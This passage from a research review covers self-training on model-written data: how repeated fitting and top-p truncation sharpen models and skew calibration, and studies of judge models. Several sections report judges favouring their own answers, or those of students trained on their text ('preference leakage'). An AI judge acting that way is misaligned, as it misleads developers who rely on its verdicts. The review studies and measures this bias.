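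Collapse and miscalibration can occur separately. A model that forgot many rare facts would have partly collapsed, but it could still be well calibrated if it became less sure of its answers about them. A model could also avoid collapse by keeping every fact, yet be badly calibrated because it gave all its answers 99% confidence. Hu and colleagues use "miscalibration" for both problems, but measuring collapse requires comparing a model's texts with the original texts, while measuring calibration requires comparing its confidence with its accuracy. The three collapse studies report losses, perplexities and test scores, which can't show whether the models became overconfident.

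### Why exact samples give no systematic push

A model that trains on its own answers might seem bound to grow surer of them. Sumit and colleagues show why this doesn't follow. Training moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that makes the training answer $y$ more probable, which is the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y)$. If the answers are exact samples from the model's own distribution, the average gradient is

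$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step weights the gradient of each answer's log-probability by how often the model gives that answer. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so the weight cancels the divisor. This leaves the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to 1.

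The coat question shows the same thing with numbers. Let the only possible answers be "96", with probability $p = 0.80$, and "100", with probability 0.20. Let a single adjustable number, the logit $z$, set the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A training text that ends in "96" pushes $z$ up by $1-p = 0.20$ times the learning rate. One that ends in "100" pushes it down by $p = 0.80$ times the learning rate. The average push is

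$$0.80 \times 0.20 - 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0$$

The rarer answer pushes four times as hard but turns up a quarter as often.

This argument is about the average over all the samples a model could draw. In a single run, the particular samples drawn shift the model slightly one way or the other, and the random losses that Shumailov and colleagues describe can still accumulate. But if a model sharpens quickly in every run, some feature of the training loop is probably breaking the balance.

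### Fitting the same answer twice

Developers often train on a fine-tuning dataset more than once. On the first pass, the answers are samples from the current model. By the second pass, training has changed the model, so the same answers are no longer samples from its distribution. The second pass pushes the model further in whatever direction the first one happened to move it.

Suppose the learning rate in the coat example is 1. If the sampled answer is "96", one training pass on it raises its probability from 0.80 to 0.83, and a second raises it to 0.85. If the sampled answer is "100", the probability of "96" falls to 0.64 after one pass and 0.49 after two. Averaged over the two cases, weighted by how likely each answer was to be sampled, entropy falls by about 1% after one pass and 5.5% after two.

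More updates are only part of the reason. If the model instead samples two answers separately at the start and fits each once, it also makes two updates, but its entropy falls by only 2% on average, because the answers sometimes differ and their updates then partly cancel out. With many passes over one answer, the model would become almost certain of whichever answer it had sampled, even if it had given that answer a probability of only 0.20.

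### Cutting off unlikely tokens

The way models usually generate text also breaks the balance. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95.

In the two-answer example, this changes nothing while "96" has a probability of 0.80, because the sampler must keep both answers to reach 0.95. But if the probability rises to 0.96, the sampler keeps only "96", and every training text ends that way. Each text then pushes $z$ up by 0.04, and the rare "100" that would have offset those pushes is no longer sampled.

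The effect reinforces itself because a sharper model reaches the threshold at more places in its text. In Sumit and colleagues' training loop, the top token already had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of steps in the first model, and this rose to 90% of steps after five rounds.

### Five rounds with Qwen3-1.7B

Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write one short answer to each of 3,000 trivia and search questions, using top-p sampling at 0.95. They fine-tuned the model on those answers for two passes, using LoRA, and merged the changes into its parameters. The resulting model answered the same questions in the next round. They ran the whole loop three times, each with a different random seed, and tested the models on 600 multiple-choice exam questions that were not in the training set.

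After five rounds, accuracy fell from 0.573 to 0.567, a difference of about four questions. AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.704, a change that could be due to chance. Confidence changed more clearly. With the starting model calibrated and its temperature held fixed, the overconfidence gap rose by 0.049, with a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds.

This change is modest. Uncorrected ECE rose even less, by 0.015, because the model's confidence started at 96%. It is more interesting that training on short trivia answers made the model more confident on exam questions, which it had not been trained on.

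The loss of reliability was concentrated among the most confident answers, which a cautious user would be most likely to accept. In the most confident fifth, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, or from 104 right answers out of 120 to an average of 96. AUROC barely reflected this drop because it gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, a larger fall than chance would explain in each of the three runs.

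To find the cause, Sumit and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's own answers, which fell by 60% over four rounds. They then removed repetition, truncation or both. The table shows how much entropy the model kept from one round to the next.

| Passes and sampling | Entropy kept per round | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p (standard loop) | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | 1 |
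| Two passes over half the answers, top-p | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass, top-p | 94.4% | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | 1 |

With a single pass over exact samples, entropy stayed flat, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. The paper attributes most of the sharpening to repetition and the rest to truncation, but training less also helped. In the third row, two passes over half the answers, which involve as many updates as one pass over all of them, achieved more than half of the improvement that a single pass brought. The amount of training can't be the whole cause, though, because the run in the last row made the same number of updates without losing any entropy.

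Keeping entropy flat did not keep the model calibrated. The run in the last row ended with an overconfidence gap of −0.073 on the exam questions, so the model had become underconfident. The zero-gradient argument applies to the answers the model writes in training, but its confidence on another task can still change.

Sumit and colleagues suggest that fitting tokens the model already predicts confidently sharpens its predictions, while giving more weight to tokens it predicts less confidently softens them. This explanation fits all their runs, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

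### What the remedies changed

The same study tested several ways of training differently. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probabilities out. The focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, by multiplying each token's ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as its probability $p_t$ grows:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,\log p_t$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a token predicted with probability 0.95 gets a weight of 0.0025, and one predicted with probability 0.50 gets a weight of 0.25.

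Label-free recalibration works after training instead. It sets a new temperature in each round so that the model's average entropy on the test questions matches that of the calibrated starting model. Setting this temperature requires no correct answers, although calibrating the starting model did.

The table compares results after five rounds, averaged over three seeds. The two ECE columns show expected calibration error with the starting model's temperature and after label-free recalibration.

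| Training | AUROC | Change in overconfidence gap | Accuracy, most confident fifth | ECE, old temperature | ECE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.800 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Single pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.844 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.831 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.908 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| 50% reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.881 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

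A single pass and the entropy bonus both kept the overconfidence gap close to zero. Both also had higher AUROC than the standard loop, but the differences could be due to chance. The focal loss raised AUROC more convincingly, but it also made the model markedly underconfident. Its formula helps explain why. If an answer is right 80% of the time and there is one alternative, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.80, but the focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at about 0.63.

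Training on two separately sampled answers per question, instead of one answer twice, also raised AUROC to 0.742. It lowered the gap by 0.069, about half as much as the focal loss did. Accuracy barely changed with either method.

Recalibrating the model by changing its temperature corrected the large shifts in confidence that some remedies caused, but it did not undo the smaller rise in expected calibration error (ECE) from ordinary self-training. In the runs with reference answers, recalibration cut ECE from 0.192 to 0.074, nearly matching a temperature fitted to the correct answers. In the standard loop, it did not lower ECE, and even a temperature fitted to the correct answers left it at 0.089, compared with 0.074 for the starting model after calibration.

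Sumit and colleagues recommend combining the focal loss with recalibration. The combination separated right answers from wrong ones better than the recalibrated standard loop did, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.699, but its ECE of 0.094 was no better than the standard loop's.

Filtering answers by confidence may increase overconfidence. In one run, keeping the half of the answers that the model was most confident in raised the overconfidence gap by 0.046, while keeping a random half changed it by −0.003. Other researchers have proved that a related filter prevents collapse under certain conditions, so a method that prevents collapse could still increase overconfidence. A single run with one filter is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because selecting confident answers trains the model on the texts most likely to sharpen its predictions.

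The comparison of remedies covers one small model, one set of 600 questions, and confidence read from the letters A to D. Sumit and colleagues repeated only the recalibration tests on an 8-billion-parameter model. They didn't correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons, and with three seeds they couldn't tell whether the focal loss had any effect beyond that of reduced training. They designed the study to test whether calibration declines before accuracy does, but only one of the three runs supported this. They drew the distinction between overall confidence and discrimination after seeing the data.

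### Why reference answers made the model underconfident

Researchers who study model collapse often recommend mixing in original data. To test this, Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers in each round with the reference answers that came with the questions. Measured from a calibrated start, the overconfidence gap changed by −0.190, the largest shift of any method they ran with three seeds. Accuracy was 0.569, so the model's confidence fell without a loss of skill on the test. Raw expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.072, which would look like a clear success without the measurement from a calibrated start.

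Training on reference answers made the model less confident, whereas top-p sampling made it more confident. The entropy of its output grew by 31% per round, compared with a 20% fall in the standard loop. Most of a model's own answers are ones it considers likely, so they cause small updates, but a reference answer may be a name it had given a probability of 0.01, which causes a large update. If the model can't predict which questions will have such surprising answers, it can reduce its loss only by spreading its probability more widely on every question.

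Some of that loss of confidence may have been appropriate for the trivia questions. If the model gave its trivia answers 80% confidence and only 40% were right, training on reference answers would lower its confidence to 40%. The starting model was already calibrated on the exam questions, a different task, so the same drop in confidence made it underconfident there. Measuring calibration on the trivia questions would have tested this explanation, but the study didn't do so.

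Confidence did not settle at a good level with a smaller share of reference answers. A run with 25% ended with a gap of −0.139. Most of the drop in confidence came in the first round, after which the half of the data written by the model began to raise it again.

Training on model-written answers made the model more confident, while training on reference answers from collections that people had compiled made it less confident. This is relevant to comparing human-written and model-written data, but the reference answers were also more often correct and less predictable to the model. The source, correctness or predictability of the answers could have caused the shift in confidence. A test with correct answers written by another model would help separate these effects.

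### When sharpening improves answers

Some developers want self-training to sharpen a model. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as shifting a model towards the answers it rates most highly itself. In the simplest version, the rating is the answer's log-probability. They explain how sharpening can improve a model without any new information, starting from the observation that models are often better at judging answers than at generating them.

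One of their methods samples several answers per question and fine-tunes the model on the most probable one. With three samples of the coat question, the selected answer is "96" unless all three say "100", so it appears in the data 99.2% of the time instead of 80%. Another method uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. With log-probability as the reward, the best policy is

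$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

For $\beta = 1$, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 0.80 and 0.20 into 0.94 and 0.06. A weaker penalty sharpens the model further.

Whether sharpening helps depends on how often the model's most probable answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, gives its favourite a probability of 0.80 every time, and the favourite is right 80 times. The model gets 68 right on average if it samples its answers, and 80 if it always gives its favourite. A model that has learned through sharpening to always give its favourite also assigns that answer a probability near 1. Its accuracy has risen by 12 percentage points, but its confidence is now about 20 points higher than its accuracy.

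In their experiments, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and can miss the most probable complete answer. Fine-tuning on answers selected this way also improved accuracy. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how much confidence rose with it.

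Truncation can also be useful, although it contributed to the sharpening in Sumit and colleagues' loop. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned them on these solutions without checking their correctness. This raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on a set of recent coding problems from 42.4% to 55.3%. At different sampling temperatures, the original model scored only 41.3% to 43.5%.

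Zhang and colleagues argue that code contains two kinds of position. At some, only one token makes sense, such as a variable name that the program has already fixed, and any probability on other tokens can lead to errors. At others, several tokens begin different but workable solutions. Sampling with truncation removes the unlikely tokens at the first kind of position, while a high temperature keeps the alternatives probable at the second. In the coat example, sampling at a temperature of 2 would produce "96" only 67% of the time, so training on the samples would make the model less confident in that answer.

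The results fit this account. After self-training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 54.1% of hard problems at least once in five attempts, up from 31.1%. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by less. A model that had become fixed on one solution per problem would gain little from extra attempts. These scores don't measure calibration, but they show that self-training with altered sampling can make answers more accurate without making them all alike.

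### Repeated revision

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that iterative self-improvement makes models increasingly overconfident. But most of its experiments involve no training. A model answers an exam question, writes feedback on its answer, revises it, and repeats the cycle with the same parameters. The text that accumulates in the prompt could raise the model's confidence, but this is a different process from self-training.

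The paper tests Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU. By the fifth round of training, both models' high-confidence answers had become less accurate. The paper charts expected calibration error (ECE), but its text says only that Llama-2's ECE did not exceed 0.7 and was lower than the DeepSeek-distilled model's. An ECE near 0.7 would be extraordinarily high. If it came entirely from overconfidence, accuracy could be at most 30%, on a test where guessing scores 25%. Figures that high could reflect errors in extracting the models' answers or probabilities, as well as bad calibration.

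In the part of the study that did involve training, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on another team's dataset of corrected answers. This improved Llama's accuracy and calibration compared with basic prompting, but left the other model with the lowest accuracy of all the methods and one of the highest ECEs. Since the models weren't trained on their own successive answers, these results provide little evidence about repeated self-training.

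The paper is also inconsistent about when to recalibrate the model's confidence. Its abstract recommends recalibrating after every round, but in its results, ECE is lowest when recalibration is done once, after all the rounds. The results fit better with the idea that each revision can undo an earlier correction.

### A "confidence gap" between perplexities

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 5,000 chest X-ray reports. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on 5,000 new reports written by the first model, and so on for four generations. The last model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones. The researchers call this ratio a 196-fold "confidence gap" and describe the model as overconfident.

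The ratio doesn't measure calibration, because neither perplexity compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. Both are signs of collapse. A perplexity of 1.08 means that the model gave the tokens of its own reports a typical probability of 0.93, which shows severe sharpening, since it wrote nearly the same report every time. A perplexity of 211.5 on real reports shows that it had lost the ability to predict how doctors write.

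Even a model trained only on real reports would have a gap by this measure, because reports sampled at a low temperature are always easier to predict than human ones. The perplexity of 211.5 was 39 times that of the first model, so the first model's perplexity on real text was about 5.4. If its perplexity on its own reports was near 1.1, its gap would already have been almost fivefold. The reported gap with 75% real data in each generation was 5.1-fold, which is hardly evidence of lingering overconfidence. The paper also gives a different figure elsewhere for the gap after purely synthetic training, 140-fold.

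Several features of the training loop sharpen a model. He and colleagues made up to ten passes over each generation's reports and sampled from at most 50 candidate tokens at each step. They also used a sampling temperature of 0.7, which would raise the share of "96" in the coat example from 80% to 88%. One would expect such a loop to produce the narrowing, and a single pass over exact samples might have produced much less.

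Another experiment in the study is more relevant to false confidence. A model that wrote reports from real X-rays was trained over several generations on its predecessors' text. The share of reports that gave an all-clear despite a serious finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. This matters more to patients than perplexity does, but it measures missed findings, not how confident the model was. The details are also hard to reconcile. In the last generation, 95.2% of the reports supposedly classed the X-ray as normal, while the model supposedly identified a collapsed lung in 95.2% of the images.

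He and colleagues could have measured calibration by comparing the probability that the model gave to each finding, such as fluid around the lungs, with the X-ray's label. Their dataset had labels for 14 such findings.

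## Does model-written data change which answers a model prefers?

Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers can change which answers it prefers as a judge, but in the main experiment on this question, the base model mattered more than the data. There is more evidence that judges often favour their own answers and those from related models or models trained on their text. Training on a judge's text makes a model's writing suit that judge, but doesn't necessarily give the model the judge's preferences.

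### Students as judges

Shimabucoro and colleagues use the term "passive inheritance" for traits that a student model picks up from a teacher model without anyone intending it. In 2024, they trained three models that are now old, LLaMa2-7B, LLaMa2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, for one epoch each on answers from LLaMa2-7B or Mixtral. The prompts did not ask for any of the traits that the researchers later measured.

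The judging tests covered LLaMa2-7B, Mixtral, and the four models made by training each of them on its own answers or the other's. All six answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a common test of instruction following, then picked the better answer in every possible pair of answers to the same prompt. A separate set of 650 instructions, each with four human verdicts, showed how often the models agreed with people.

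Agreement between models rose by up to 13.2% after fine-tuning. LLaMa2-7B agreed with people 4.60 percentage points more often after training on answers from Mixtral, the stronger model, while Mixtral agreed with people 9.89 points less often after training on LLaMa2-7B's answers. Training on answers from one model family also raised the trained model's preference for that family's answers by a few points.

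Mixtral's lower agreement with people may reflect a loss of ability as well as a change in preferences. Its average score on seven reasoning tests fell from 70.2 to 65.6 after training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, but only to 69.4 after training on its own. A model that understands answers less well will agree with people less often, even if it favours the same qualities as before.

A student model's preferences depended more on which model it started from than on whose answers it learned from. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that overriding the original preferences would take more data and longer training. They trained lightly, making one pass through the data and using a form of LoRA on compressed copies of the models.

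### Students that moved away from their teachers

The same training changed how the students wrote. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of their answers to 100 test prompts, and the students' toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model write 25 continuations of each of 300 provocative prompts, then averaged the scores of the most toxic continuation for each prompt.

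| Student | Teacher | Student's length, before and after | Teacher's length | Student's toxicity, before and after | Teacher's toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | Itself | 197, 191 | 197 | 71.7, 64.4 | 71.7 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Mixtral | 197, 330 | 148 | 71.7, 77.2 | 65.2 |
| LLaMa2-13B | LLaMa2-7B | 199, 257 | 197 | 64.2, 79.7 | 71.7 |
| LLaMa2-13B | Mixtral | 199, 285 | 148 | 64.2, 80.5 | 65.2 |
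| Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 148, 346 | 197 | 65.2, 86.5 | 71.7 |
| Mixtral | Itself | 148, 134 | 148 | 65.2, 71.1 | 65.2 |

In the four pairings where the student learned from a different model, neither the length nor the toxicity of its text ended up between its own starting value and the teacher's, so "inheritance" is a poor description of these changes. For example, LLaMa2-7B learned from a model that wrote shorter and less toxic text, but its own text became longer and more toxic. Toxicity rose in five of the six pairings, including one in which Mixtral learned from itself.

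After training on model-written answers, social bias rose in some cases and fell in others. The test measured whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, with 0 meaning no bias. Mixtral's age bias fell from 24.9 to 16.9 after training on LLaMa2-7B's answers but rose to 32.0 after training on its own. LLaMa2-13B's disability bias rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, although LLaMa2-7B itself scored only 5.7.

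These results show that the choice of teacher matters, because the same student, trained on the same prompts, turned out differently with different teachers. They can't show whether synthetic data has effects that human-written data lacks, because Shimabucoro and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and trained no student on human-written answers. Fine-tuning of any kind might have weakened whatever kept the models' toxicity down, in which case human answers to the same prompts would have raised it too.

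The version of the study published at EMNLP in November 2024 has a new subtitle, *Leveraging Active Inheritance to Target Non-Differentiable Objectives*, which emphasizes the other half of the work, steering student models on purpose.

### Choosing answers to steer a trait

"Active inheritance" means selecting training answers for a trait that the developer wants the student to have. For each prompt, the developer collects $k$ candidate answers, scores each with a function $f$, and trains the student on the highest-scoring one:

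$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}} f(y_i)$$

To make a student wordier, for instance, a developer could collect five answers to the coat question and train it on the longest. Ordinary training can't optimise length directly, because a token count provides no gradient for updating the parameters. Selection avoids this problem because the student still learns by predicting the next token.

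Shimabucoro and colleagues trained student models on answers selected for length, varied vocabulary (a higher score means more varied wording), or low toxicity. The candidate answers came either from five different models or from several attempts by one model. As a control, they trained other students on a randomly chosen candidate for each prompt.

| Trait and student | Before | Five models, random | Five models, selected | One model, random | One model, selected |
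|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, LLaMa2-7B | 196 | 344 | 326 | 184 | 211 |
| Length, Mixtral | 148 | 303 | 321 | 290 | 313 |
| Vocabulary, LLaMa2-7B | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Vocabulary, Mixtral | 55.5 | 55.9 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Toxicity, LLaMa2-7B | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Toxicity, Mixtral | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 | 70.3 | 43.2 |

Mixtral's answers more than doubled in length when it trained on the longest of five candidates, but they also doubled when it trained on a random one, so much of the increase did not come from selecting for length. LLaMa2-7B wrote less after training on the longest of the five. Selection clearly reduced toxicity, which fell by 21 to 29 points, while training on random candidates lowered it slightly or raised it. For vocabulary, the result was 7 to 12 points higher with selection than with random candidates.

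The toxicity result calls for caution because Perspective API scored both the candidates and the trained students. The students may have learned to write what that service rates as harmless. In one of the printed examples, the trained model avoids a toxic continuation by replying that it can't write profanity or insults, so some of the improvement may come from refusals. Steering also lowered Mixtral's average on the seven reasoning tests by 1.5 to 4.2 points, while LLaMa2-7B's average stayed within one point of its starting value.

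These experiments steered how students write, but did not test whether a student trained on long answers also favours them when it acts as a judge. However, developers often have a judge model choose the best of several candidate answers for training. The judge's preferences then replace $f$, and any bias towards certain authors carries over into the student's training data.

### Judges that favour their own text

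In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, seeing every pair in both orders. All three favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

A model that writes better summaries should prefer its own. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with a probability of 0.5. These probabilities add up to 1.2, but they would add up to 1 if both models judged by the same standard of quality. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1 for each pair of models. The models also reversed many of their choices when the order of the summaries changed. GPT-4 did so 25%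 of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

The researchers suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. Across all the fine-tuned models, those that recognised their own text better also favoured it more. None of the training examples indicated which summary was better, so training a model only to identify authorship can change its preferences as a judge.

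It is less certain that recognition causes the preference. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference as the others, which is consistent with a causal link. But the researchers acknowledge that some other property could drive both. They also gave the judges false labels saying who wrote each summary. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring the summary labelled as their own. On the other, the labels made no clear difference.

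None of this controls directly for quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Beyond the Surface* by having three other models judge the same answers. Their "DBG score" is the share of comparisons a judge awards to its own answers minus the share that the three reference judges award to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the reference judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's figure is not evidence of favouritism.

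Self-preference was much stronger in small models by this measure. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored only 2.1. However, the score doesn't distinguish favouritism from poor judgement. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers 50% of the time. If the reference judges picked those answers 8% of the time, the random judge would have a DBG score of 42. The smallest Qwen model was paired with a far stronger one, and it may have been unable to tell good answers from bad.

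*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases in which a judge model's own answer is objectively better from those in which it is worse. It finds that much of the self-preference of capable models is legitimate, because their own answer is better. Harmful self-preference, where the judge prefers its own worse answer, occurs mainly on questions that the judge itself gets wrong. Strong models get fewer questions wrong, but they favour their own answer more strongly when they are wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduces harmful self-preference.

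### How large the effect is in newer models

Estimates from 2026 of how much models favor their own answers range from no effect to more than one place in a ranking. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical questions, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than other judges did. For answers from any model in the judge's family, the difference was 1.27 positions, though this average includes the judge's own answers. Removing the scoring criteria, which could reward a certain style, left the effect at 1.26 positions.

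Two smaller studies found little preference among models for their own or their family's writing. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Gemma judge and a LLaMA judge favoured their own families by 3.80 and 2.63 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.78 points harder on its family than the other judges were. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions of neural circuits an average score of 0.48, and a Gemini judge gave them 0.58.

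Judges also share preferences, so in a study with only one judge, a shared preference could look like self-preference. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) had eleven models write a cover letter for the same candidate and job. The evaluators largely agreed on which models' letters were best, with an average rank correlation of 0.63, and all of them marked down letters from models small enough to run on local hardware. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the correlation fell to 0.27 and self-preference became more prominent.

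One explanation for family preference is that judges favour text they can easily predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares how judges from the same family and from other families rate the same answer. The average log-probability per token was 0.69 higher for answers from a judge's own family, which makes each token about twice as probable on average. Statistically, this difference accounts for part of the family preference, but a smaller effect remains. If predictability is the cause, training a student on a teacher's text should make the teacher favour the student's answers more.

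### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge model gives a student model extra credit because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. They call this extra credit preference leakage. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a pretrained student on each set of answers. The same three models then judged pairs of these students on two sets of test questions.

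Take the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Let $a$ be the share of wins that GPT-4o gives its own student, $b$ the share that Gemini gives that same student, and $m$ the average of the two. The researchers' score averages the relative advantage that each student gets from its own teacher. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \frac{a-b}{4m(1-m)}$$

If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, the score is the difference between the win rates the two judges give the same student. The table shows the average score over the two test sets.

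| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs in most pairs of models. But every large score involves Gemini, and the formula doesn't identify which of the two judges is biased. GPT-4o and LLaMA may prefer such similar answers that neither favors its own student, or Gemini may be unusual. Three teachers are too few to determine how common the problem is.

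The judge's bias toward the students was weaker when the judge was more distantly related to the teacher. The Mistral students' score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash, and to 2.8% when they were older relatives such as GPT-3.5. The bias also persisted when a Mistral model trained on a teacher's answers wrote the data for a new student. The original teachers still favoured these indirect students by about 20%.

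Leakage also depends on how the student learns. In one test, the student first trained on data that Li and colleagues describe as human-written, and the teachers then only chose the better of two answers for direct preference optimisation. The leakage score was 5.2%. Showing a student four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, without training, produced no leakage. Leakage seems to come mainly from imitating the teacher's text.

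Li and colleagues also replaced part of each teacher's answers with human-written data. The score rose with the share of teacher-written text, and they found no safe threshold. This experiment comes closer to a comparison with human data than the work by Shimabucoro and colleagues, but it measures the effect of diluting the teacher-written text. With no synthetic text, the two students would have trained on the same human answers, so their score would be near zero whatever those answers were like.

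When asked to identify their own students' text, the judges performed at about chance level, although a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Self-recognition, which Panickssery and colleagues propose as an explanation for self-preference, therefore doesn't easily explain this result. Style is a more plausible explanation. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had a similar effect. For LLaMA and Gemini, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

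Another test compared GPT-4's verdicts with human verdicts on answers from models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which had learned from GPT models. GPT-4 erred in favour of these models more often than against them, by 17.8 percentage points. The most effective remedy estimated the bias on a separate set of examples and corrected for it, which reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Neither telling GPT-4 to be fair nor paraphrasing the answers helped. A general preference for long or polished answers could also explain the errors, and the test cannot rule this out because no unrelated judge assessed the same pairs.

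Preference leakage can mislead a developer who uses one model both to write training data and to judge the model trained on it. The trained model's score may rise because its style has moved closer to the judge's. A judge from an unrelated model family, or a sample of human verdicts, would help reveal this.

### Does the judge's own taste change?

The leakage experiments trained the students but not the judges. Testing whether training changes a judge's preferences requires comparing the same judge at different stages of training. Chen and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no general increase in self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference (DBG) score fell from 25.6 points to 0.2, perhaps because tuning made it a more competent judge. They also found that training two different types of model on the same dataset reduced self-preference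 in both, probably because it made the models' answers more alike.

A more detailed study, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The researchers had every version write 200 very short stories and judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They measured how predictable a story was by its average loss per token, the quantity that training minimises.

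Post-training made the writing more predictable. An outside model found the trained versions' stories 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. If taste had followed writing, the judges would have come to favour predictable stories. To test this, the researchers modelled the probability $p_x$ that a judge picks story $x$ over story $y$ as

$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y)$$

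where $s$ is a story's average loss per token and $\ell$ its length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable of two equally long stories.

The value of $b$ hardly changed. For OLMo-2 it was −0.057 before post-training and −0.069 at the end. For Zephyr it went from 0.024 to 0.076, a slight shift away from predictable stories. With only ten writing prompts, the study could have missed a small shift. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimate that the probability of picking the more predictable story could have risen by up to 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 for the most unequal pairs. The result therefore rules out a large change in preference but not a modest one, which for OLMo-2 could be enough to double the original preference.

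Post-training did make the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared. When asked which of two texts was "more creative", the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Every version reliably preferred the story when asked which text was "better". The researchers did not vary who wrote the training data, so these changes reflect post-training as a whole.

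## Can a preference pass through data that never mention it?

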